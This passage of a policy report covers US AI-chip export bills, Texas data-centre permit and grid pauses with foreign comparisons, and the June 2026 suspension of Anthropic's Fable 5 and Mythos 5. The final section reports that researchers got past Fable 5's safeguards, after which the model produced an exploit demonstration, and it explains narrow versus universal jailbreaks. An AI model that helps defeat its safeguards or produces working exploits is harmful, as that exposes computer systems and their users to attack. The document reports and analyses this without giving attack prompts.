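Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had moved in July to put this bill and two others into the annual defence bill. The others are the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. They gained support in November, after media reports linked Huang to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has tested that suspicion. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites people familiar with the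 talks who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to include all three. Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip measure removed from the previous year's bill.

Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act vary because the text kept changing. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the bill as introduced would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale the president wanted.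 Lau and colleagues describe a later draft that permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China. Eastland, writing a few days later, reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation newer than the H200.

US law now lets the Commerce Department allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A statutory ban would remove that choice for Blackwell chips, but only for 18 months if the temporary version passed and Congress did not renew it. Officials would still decide on H200 exports. The bill also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres, so it could give the November rule some of the statutory support it lacks, depending on the final wording.

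### Telling evasion, substitution and reversal apart

The controls can fail because Chinese developers evade them or find substitutes for American chips, or because the US government changes its mind. Each cause needs a different remedy. More inspectors and location checks would help against evasion, but they would not stop developers from using Huawei chips or chips that the US government has licensed. Congress can prevent some reversals by writing the limits into law. If substitution is the main cause, tighter enforcement would achieve less and less, and a government would do better to prepare for capable Chinese models than to try to prevent them.

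Reversal is the easiest to document because the government makes the decisions itself. BIS could publish how many chips of each class it approved, how many shipped, and when. If Chinese computing capacity jumped after a licensing change and the growth matched the licensed shipments, the cause would be clear. According to the records, the government gave up its restriction in the case of the 880,000 chips, but that decision had put no chips in China by May.

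To measure evasion, officials would need to compare the chips sold to each foreign data centre with the chips still there. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that draws far less electricity than its declared chips need is either leaving them idle or no longer has them. The monthly reports under the November rule will help less because they cover recipients with American headquarters, the group BIS trusts most. For rented chips, officials would need records of computing power by customer and ultimate parent. Data centres will now have to collect these records but do not routinely have to publish them.

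Evidence of substitution would have to come largely from China. It would include how many working chips Huawei and its competitors deliver, whose factories made the silicon, and which chips developers used to train their best models. The deadline of 17 February 2027 may also provide evidence. If existing operators then stop serving Chinese customers and Chinese developers keep the same pace, the developers probably have other sources of computing power or need less of it. If they slow down, rented chips mattered, and closing this route earlier would have had an effect. Either result would be easier to interpret if BIS published how many licences it granted to existing operators, because generous licensing could leave Chinese access almost unchanged even with the rule in force.

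The causes also reinforce one another. A Chinese company that has seen the US government ban the H20, allow it and then offer the H200 has reason to order from Huawei even when American chips are on sale. Comparing orders for Chinese chips before and after each American announcement would show how strong this effect is. Only reversal now has official figures, so it may look like the largest of the three causes simply because it is the best recorded.

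## Pauses on data-centre permits and grid connections

The US government controls where advanced chips go, but state and local governments decide whether the data centres that house them get grid connections, environmental permits and land. In 2026 several state and local governments stopped granting some of these. Texas is the most important case. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States will be built there.

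### Two pauses in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, courted AI companies in 2025. By the summer of 2026, many voters objected to the data centres, and a poll put him one point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. In July, Hinojosa called for a halt to all data-centre approvals until the legislature could pass new protections.

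On 3 August, Texas Governor Abbott directed the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any could move forward. Developers had to disclose their public subsidies, power and water use, effects on neighbours, and owners (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Abbott said he needed the audit because some data centres had not complied with an earlier state survey of water and power use (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026).

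ERCOT responded to Abbott's letter the same day. It paused approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, the National Law Review reports. It also paused "Batch Zero", its first attempt to study the combined demand of large connection requests and divide the available capacity among them. The commission had approved Batch Zero less than seven weeks earlier, on 18 June, after more than 200 hours of discussion and 290 written comments, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

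The second pause came on 21 September, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which regulates air pollution and construction runoff, to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT completed its audit. Mondaq (2026) notes that he set no end date.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. Abbott's September letter had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. When permitting resumed, ERCOT had collected answers but had not completed its review. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites Politico reporting that one of the first permits went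 to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase, its company town.

Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* treated this as the end of the whole freeze. But 1,800 is roughly the number of requests in ERCOT's queue, and a building permit does not connect a site to the grid. The National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that anyone had lifted the grid pause. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT still planned on 3 December to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on 17 December.

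### What the 474 gigawatts mean

In early August, developers were asking ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The grid's record peak was 91.1 gigawatts, set on 22 July, according to GovTech (2026). Requests had grown from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to 410 in March 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog, and to 438 by mid-June.

Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said of this demand in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Developers can ask for power at several sites before choosing one, and an early place in the queue is valuable even to a company without tenants or financing.

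On 3 September, a month into the grid pause, ERCOT sorted the large projects submitted for Batch Zero. The classifications are conditional.

| Class | Projects | Gigawatts | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 | Earlier studies are sufficient |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | The batch study decides how much power each project gets, and when |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 | The project must wait for a later batch |

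These September figures add up to 496.5 gigawatts, more than the 474 reported in August, even though they cover only 735 projects and the August queue held more than 1,800. They therefore cannot be a breakdown of the August total, and dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of the queue that is real. Developers may have enlarged their requests, or ERCOT may have counted them differently.

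The sorting is consistent with an earlier forecast. Webb reported in August that officials thought up to 200 gigawatts could qualify for Batch Zero, with 65 the most likely amount to be built by 2032. The top two classes total 194.3 gigawatts, and the top class alone totals 66.4. Even the top class equals nearly three-quarters of the record peak, so removing speculative requests still leaves Texas with a large problem. The excluded projects average about 810 megawatts each, compared with 325 for base load.

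### How much the pauses stopped

The grid pause did not apply to data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, to sites that generate their own power, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The utility commission also let ERCOT keep processing requests during the audit, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, which is why ERCOT could issue its classifications in September.

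Officials enforced the permit pause poorly. Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, two groups critical of the industry, noticed in October that TCEQ's automated filing system was still approving some construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 permits, shut the system down and made companies apply on paper.

Some companies kept building anyway. The Houston Chronicle checked state records and satellite images for 14 projects and found that construction had progressed at six or more, according to *The data center pause is officially over*, a post on the Texas politics blog Off the Kuff. Work continued on a $10 billion campus in Hall County after the state told its developers that their permit was suspended. The operators said they had complied with TCEQ's orders, and some said the agency had given them permission to continue. The 14 projects may not be typical, but they show that suspending a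 permit did not reliably stop construction.

The audit got more information than the earlier survey, which companies had ignored. By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had responded to more than 250 questions. The obvious explanation is that they risked losing a grid connection. But the answers are less reliable than the response rate suggests. Regulators admitted to a legislative committee in August that they had no explicit authority over the community-impact questions and would rely on voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026).

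The public may learn little from the developers' answers. ERCOT promised to publish combined results and keep individual answers confidential. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to release theirs voluntarily, but only six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT dropped its request for exact coordinates, hoping to persuade more. It will not publish the names of those that refuse.

The audit also delayed other work. ERCOT staff warned in *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that late classifications would delay the long-term demand forecast and the reliability assessment based on it. They preferred to wait because a forecast built on verified projects would be more accurate.

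### How Texas could turn the pause into rules

The pauses are far from durable rules. Abbott announced them publicly and applied them to a whole industry, but he ended the permit pause after eight weeks, while still in office. Any lasting rules will probably come from Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in 2025, a year before the pauses.

Senate Bill 6 let the utility commission write connection rules for large users, generally those of 75 megawatts or more. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that applicants must prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, which addresses one cause of the inflated queue.

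On 5 November, commission staff proposed a standard contract under this law, with comments due by 14 December. The National Law Review describes terms that would make several of Abbott's demands permanent:

- The customer pays the full cost of its connection facilities and makes non-refundable contributions towards transmission facilities. Abbott had told the commission in June to make data centres fund their own electric infrastructure.
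- A minimum bill depends on the peak demand in the contract, so a company that reserves far more power than it uses still pays for the reservation.
- The customer discloses its water and energy use, and ERCOT and commission staff can audit it. The August audit asked for similar information once, under a governor's letter.
- ERCOT can reassign a customer's transmission capacity in specified circumstances.

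A contract like this is general, published and based on a statute, and a new governor could not end it with a letter. It would not deal with noise, distance from homes or tax breaks, which need legislation. On 12 November, Senator Charles Perry filed SB 338, whose rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax abatements would take effect on 1 September 2027. The bill has 15 joint authors, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, and with Perry they make up a majority of the Senate.

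Texas legislators meet in regular session for only 140 days every two years. The next session opens on 12 January 2027. If they pass nothing by the end of May, they must wait until the 2029 session unless the governor calls a special one.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature acts. Legislators who favour data centres lose little by blocking a bill while permits are issued normally, but a moratorium would give them a reason to pass one. Opponents of data centres could then hold out for stricter terms. The theory of temporary legislation predicts the same, because legislators compare a bill with what happens if it fails.

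Hinojosa's legal power to impose a pause is uncertain. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that its length will depend on negotiations with the legislature and on how far her administration's authority extends. According to Energy News Beat, Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved. Abbott's decision to resume permits in November therefore matters beyond his term, because she may be unable to withdraw permits issued before 19 January.

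### What followed pauses in Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore

Three earlier pauses show what can follow. The table sets them beside the Texan ones.

| Pause | Dates | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin area | From November 2021 | Regulator's direction to grid operators under the Electricity Regulation Act 1999 | National connection policy, December 2025 |
| Netherlands | From February 2022, for nine months | Preparatory decision under the Spatial Planning Act | National planning rules for the largest centres |
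| Singapore | 2019 to January 2022 | Government control of state land | Competitive allocation of capacity from July 2022 |
| Texas, grid | From 3 August 2026 | Governor's letter, carried out by ERCOT | Proposed standard contract; no lifting found by 28 November |
| Texas, permits | 21 September to 16 November 2026 | Governor's letter to TCEQ | Ordinary permit review |

In November 2021, Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities told grid operators to judge data centres' applications to connect by their location, whether the site could supply its own power on demand, and whether it could reduce its use when the grid was short of power. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then saw little prospect of new connections around Dublin before 2028, so the direction worked much like a freeze there, though Ireland never formally banned data centres. By 2024, data centres were using 22 per cent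 of the country's metered electricity.

The regulator did not settle its policy for large users until December 2025, four years after the direction. New data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. After a transition period, they must also meet at least 80 per cent of their annual use from additional renewable power generated in Ireland. The policy kept the main idea of the temporary criteria, that a data centre should support the grid it draws from, and turned it into specific obligations.

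The Dutch government used a preparatory decision, a legal tool that holds back development for a set period while officials write a new planning rule. From February 2022, it stopped new data centres that would cover more than 10 hectares and draw 70 megawatts or more, except in two northern areas that already had large ones. The government then put similar limits into its national planning rules. Officials knew from the beginning that the restriction would end unless they replaced it, and what kind of rule had to replace it, whereas Abbott's letters had no planned replacement.

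Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centres in 2019 and ended the pause in January 2022. That July, two government agencies invited companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity and required high energy efficiency. A year later, they provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. The criteria were public, but officials still chose the winners, so the new system gave companies less certainty than the Dutch planning rule.

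All three governments replaced their pauses with a policy. This is encouraging but weak evidence about pauses in general, since pauses that lapse without a replacement attract less attention. These governments also had more control than Abbott over the policy that followed. A regulator, a national planning ministry and a landowner could each write it themselves, whereas a Texas governor needs the legislature for much of it.

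### New York, local governments and the ballot measures

Other American governments have also moved to pause data-centre development. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a year-long pause on building the largest data centres, and President Trump criticised her for it, according to The Business Journal (2026). Tom's Hardware puts the threshold at 50 megawatts. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a moratorium. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

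In November, voters across the country passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI and data centres, so it does not show how many voters were thinking about electricity bills and how many about AI models.

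A ballot measure is usually more likely to last than a governor's letter, because voters adopt a published text that an official normally cannot withdraw alone. But most local measures bind only one city or county, and a developer can look for land in the next one. Forty such measures could move construction elsewhere without reducing it much.

### The cases for and against a pause

Builders point first to tax revenue. HPPR's *Study* (2026) reports an estimate that data centres will bring Texas governments $5.1 billion a year by 2028 and make up almost 22 per cent of the state's commercial and industrial tax base. The consultancy TXP produced the estimate for Texans for Economic Liberty, an advocacy group. Because there is no central list of data centres and the taxes they pay, TXP based the estimate on their expected electricity use, including that of sites still under construction. The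 estimate therefore assumes that those sites open and run roughly as planned. An earlier industry-funded study found nearly $1.6 billion in local property taxes for 2024.

Tax breaks reduce the benefit. HPPR cites a Texas Tribune count of at least 53 local tax-break agreements worth more than $1 billion in total. The state's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost an estimated $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period and is projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Property taxes go to local governments in Texas, while the state bears much of the cost of the sales-tax exemption, so a county can gain substantially from a project that costs the state money.

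Job estimates differ even more. Kern reports that Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Stargate in Abilene, a campus built for OpenAI, but that the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the site at about 100. He adds that Abilene's sales-tax revenue through May was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that rents had risen by nearly 50 per cent.

The builders' fairest complaint is about timing. Most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus. Ten days after the deadline, Abbott stopped the study. If companies cannot predict whether a state will follow its own procedure, they will demand a higher return or build elsewhere.

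Parts of the industry welcomed the Texas audit. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Axios that a well-conducted review could "showcase the good actors" (*Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals*, 2026). Executives at Sempra, the parent of the Texas utility Oncor, supported the pause because they wanted lasting arrangements amid growing public opposition (Penrod, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*, 2026). Serious developers gain if the audit removes speculative rivals ahead of them in the queue.

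Communities say they have had too little influence over projects that affect their water, power and surroundings. Hinojosa told CNN that data centres had moved into mostly rural areas where "there are no rules and laws to protect Texans" (The Korea Times, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*, 2026). She wants companies to stop using confidentiality agreements that hide details of projects from residents. Parts of Texas face drought, and new gas plants built for data centres add pollution.

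Collingridge's dilemma supports pausing before construction starts, because that is when a county has the most room to bargain for a different cooling system or a site farther from homes. A pause is useful to residents if officials use the time to set such conditions, which is why some critics thought Abbott's pause was too weak. Sid Miller, Texas's Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle" without legislation behind it.

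The state can meet some of these goals without a pause. For example, it can make data centres pay for power lines under Senate Bill 6 while still approving new centres. The case for a pause is stronger where the harm is local and hard to reverse, such as a large new demand on a scarce water source, and where officials do not yet have the facts to judge it.

### Power as a means of overseeing AI

Electricity rules let a state decide how much new computing capacity connects to its grid, when it connects and who pays, but not what a model may do. ERCOT's questions concerned power, water, subsidies, neighbours and ownership. The answers would not show whether a data centre was training a frontier model or running video recommendations, and a pause delays both uses equally.

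A pause also affects only future capacity. Cobler reports that 335 data centres were already operating in Texas when the pause there began. Six of Stargate's eight buildings were finished by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, during both pauses, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Stargate is directly important to frontier AI, and it seems to have been completed on schedule because it already had its approvals. Since new sites often take one to three years to build, a four-month delay would mostly affect the models of 2027 and later.

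Developers can also run data centres without a grid connection. Under the Batch Zero framework, a site with its own generators and no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, although it may have to register with the utility commission. The day after Abbott's August letter, lawyers writing for Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT. Texas has plenty of gas, and Kern describes a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft off the grid.

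Such a plant still needs an air permit. For eight weeks, the grid pause was supposed to block new connections and the permit pause was supposed to block new gas plants. But TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of Abbott's September letter, according to a FracTracker and Public Citizen report that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied, "No permits have been approved." Since 16 November, the state has been issuing air permits while the grid pause apparently continues, which favours companies that burn gas on site. Generating power on site protects other grid customers from the extra demand but may expose neighbours to more pollution.

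Ireland dealt with this problem more deliberately. Its government said in 2022 that data centres running mainly on their own fossil-fuel generators, with no grid connection, would conflict with national policy. The 2025 connection policy then required data centres to provide on-site or nearby generation as a service to the grid, so that they could not use their own generation simply to avoid regulation.

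Companies can also build elsewhere. They can stay in Texas but build outside ERCOT's territory, for instance in El Paso, where Meta has a site under construction. They can go to another state, unless Congress adopts a national moratorium, as some members have proposed. Or they can go abroad, as many operators did during and after Singapore's pause, when they built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The pause was meant to save Singapore's electricity and land, but it also helped move computing power to a country where US officials later worried about smuggled chips and Chinese customers.

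The Texas audit could still help with AI oversight because ERCOT now holds the declared owners and expected power use of several hundred planned sites, which outside researchers have to piece together from company statements and press reports. Federal officials could combine this information with records of chip shipments to help them notice a site whose power use does not fit its declared hardware. They would still need the cloud companies' records to find out who was using the chips, and ERCOT has promised to keep most of the audit responses confidential.

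## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and the voluntary agreements after it

Limits on electricity and building permits take years to affect AI models, but in June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use within hours. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend computer systems.

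| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order creating a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access; Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone |
| 18 June | Four members of the House send the department twelve questions |
| 23 June | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
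| 26 June | The department lets named organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department ends the control on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| By 7 July | Legion drops its lawsuit |
| 1 August | The deadline for the review framework passes |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" |

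### The executive order and the letter

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the voluntary review scheme. They were to write a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some people in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days, and a late change added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult.

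Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in the voluntary review scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. That requirement was legally compatible with the disclaimer, though hardly with its spirit. The disclaimer limits only the section that sets up the voluntary review, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so developers could not rely on the disclaimer as a promise.

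Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter of 12 June. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he required a licence for sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

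Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from Americans too. Officials may have intended this. According to a reporter's post copied on the aggregator Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick on a call that Anthropic would have to take the model down, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." But a copied post is weak evidence, and the letter itself restricted only foreign access.

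### The dispute over the safeguard flaw

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The administration considered the flaw grave. Sacks, as Rozenshtein recounts, spoke of a working cyberweapon. Lutnick gave a broader reason, writing that officials saw a risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what evidence he had. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation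 of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic called the flaw minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the letter, the company wrote that the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. By 30 June it had done more tests, and it reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

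Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. The comparisons also don't address the government's best argument, which is that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might give users much more than a weaker model could, even if the first result to get past them was ordinary. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities.

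Anthropic's reply depends on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a narrow jailbreak would usually unblock only those. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within that margin, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

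Who was right depends largely on whether an attacker could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That favours the company, because it is hard to reconcile with an emergency that justified withdrawing the model. But this is Anthropic's own summary of an official test, published on the day the two sides settled.

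### Whether remote use of a model is an export

When a person in Paris uses Fable 5, they send text to a server and get text back, but the model's weights do not move. To require a licence for this, the Commerce Department had to establish that the model was an item it controls and that letting someone use it counted as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both claims novel.

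The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit export law best, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled certain weights. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that he identified no other item for which they were necessary.

BIS's old opinions on renting out computing power were another obstacle, because they also covered remote use of cloud software when no technology or source code was transferred. BIS had not withdrawn them, and they were still on its website in June.

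For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a company in San Francisco that shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa has legally exported the design to Canada.

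The rule requires a release, and BIS has read that word narrowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one either. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that if their use is not a release, the department had no authority to keep foreigners in the United States from using the model. The department had a better case for restricting foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because they have access to the technology.

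The government could reply that use can give the technology away through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code. The essay argues that if handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a question a release either.

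Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers, which users plainly receive, might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary to use regulated tools for cyberattacks. This would support controlling those particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

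The regulation Lutnick cited is also a poor fit for the suspension. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for their concern. An official could add that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can open an account in France, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service with a military use.

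Lutnick also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote that the act requires an interagency and public-notice process, and asked whether the department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler confirmed in July that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and said that it did not need to. He was comparing is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications, so he did not settle whether the act's separate process for emerging technologies applied.

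The government would not have had an easier case under sanctions law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so its powers extend beyond goods. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and according to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably fall under that exemption.

### The customer's lawsuit

No court ruled on these questions. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It also argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech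 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and that Legion then dropped the case. Anthropic had more at stake but never sued over the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results from negotiation than from litigation. That is sensible advice for a single client, but if every company follows it, the courts may never decide how far the power extends.

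The outcome of a trial would have been hard to predict. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August, a judge in northern California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Courts were willing to question the government's motives, but at least some judges deferred to its view of the danger.

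### Whether export controls were a last resort

Critics of the letter objected to its use of export controls, even when they accepted its aim. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls are designed for items that move from one country to another, whereas a hosted model stays in place and people abroad use it remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly contrasts a single transfer between two parties with a service that anyone can use at any time.

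The poor fit caused practical problems. A rule about nationality does nothing to stop an American criminal from using the same flaw. Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and the department did not exempt them until 26 June. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect their systems, and allies lost some of their cyber capability, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It is unclear why the order included Mythos 5, since the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards and only selected partners had Mythos 5.

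Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing models, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks. Reddie agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable and prefers several layers of protection, including monitoring and checks on users. A government that accepts this has to decide how serious a flaw must be before it acts, but Lutnick's letter contained no such threshold.

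The administration said in its defence that it had tried persuasion first. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had contacted the company on the Friday of the letter. If that was the first contact about the flaw, officials tried persuasion for no more than a day before turning to their last resort.

The defence is more convincing if it means that the government had no better tool. The voluntary review was not yet operating, and an ordinary rule would have taken months. No statute expressly let officials suspend a dangerous model, though several bills would give them that power. Even so, officials could have used export controls more narrowly. On 26 June they exempted named organisations and Anthropic's staff by letter, and they could have included the same exemptions in their first letter.

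### The terms on which access returned

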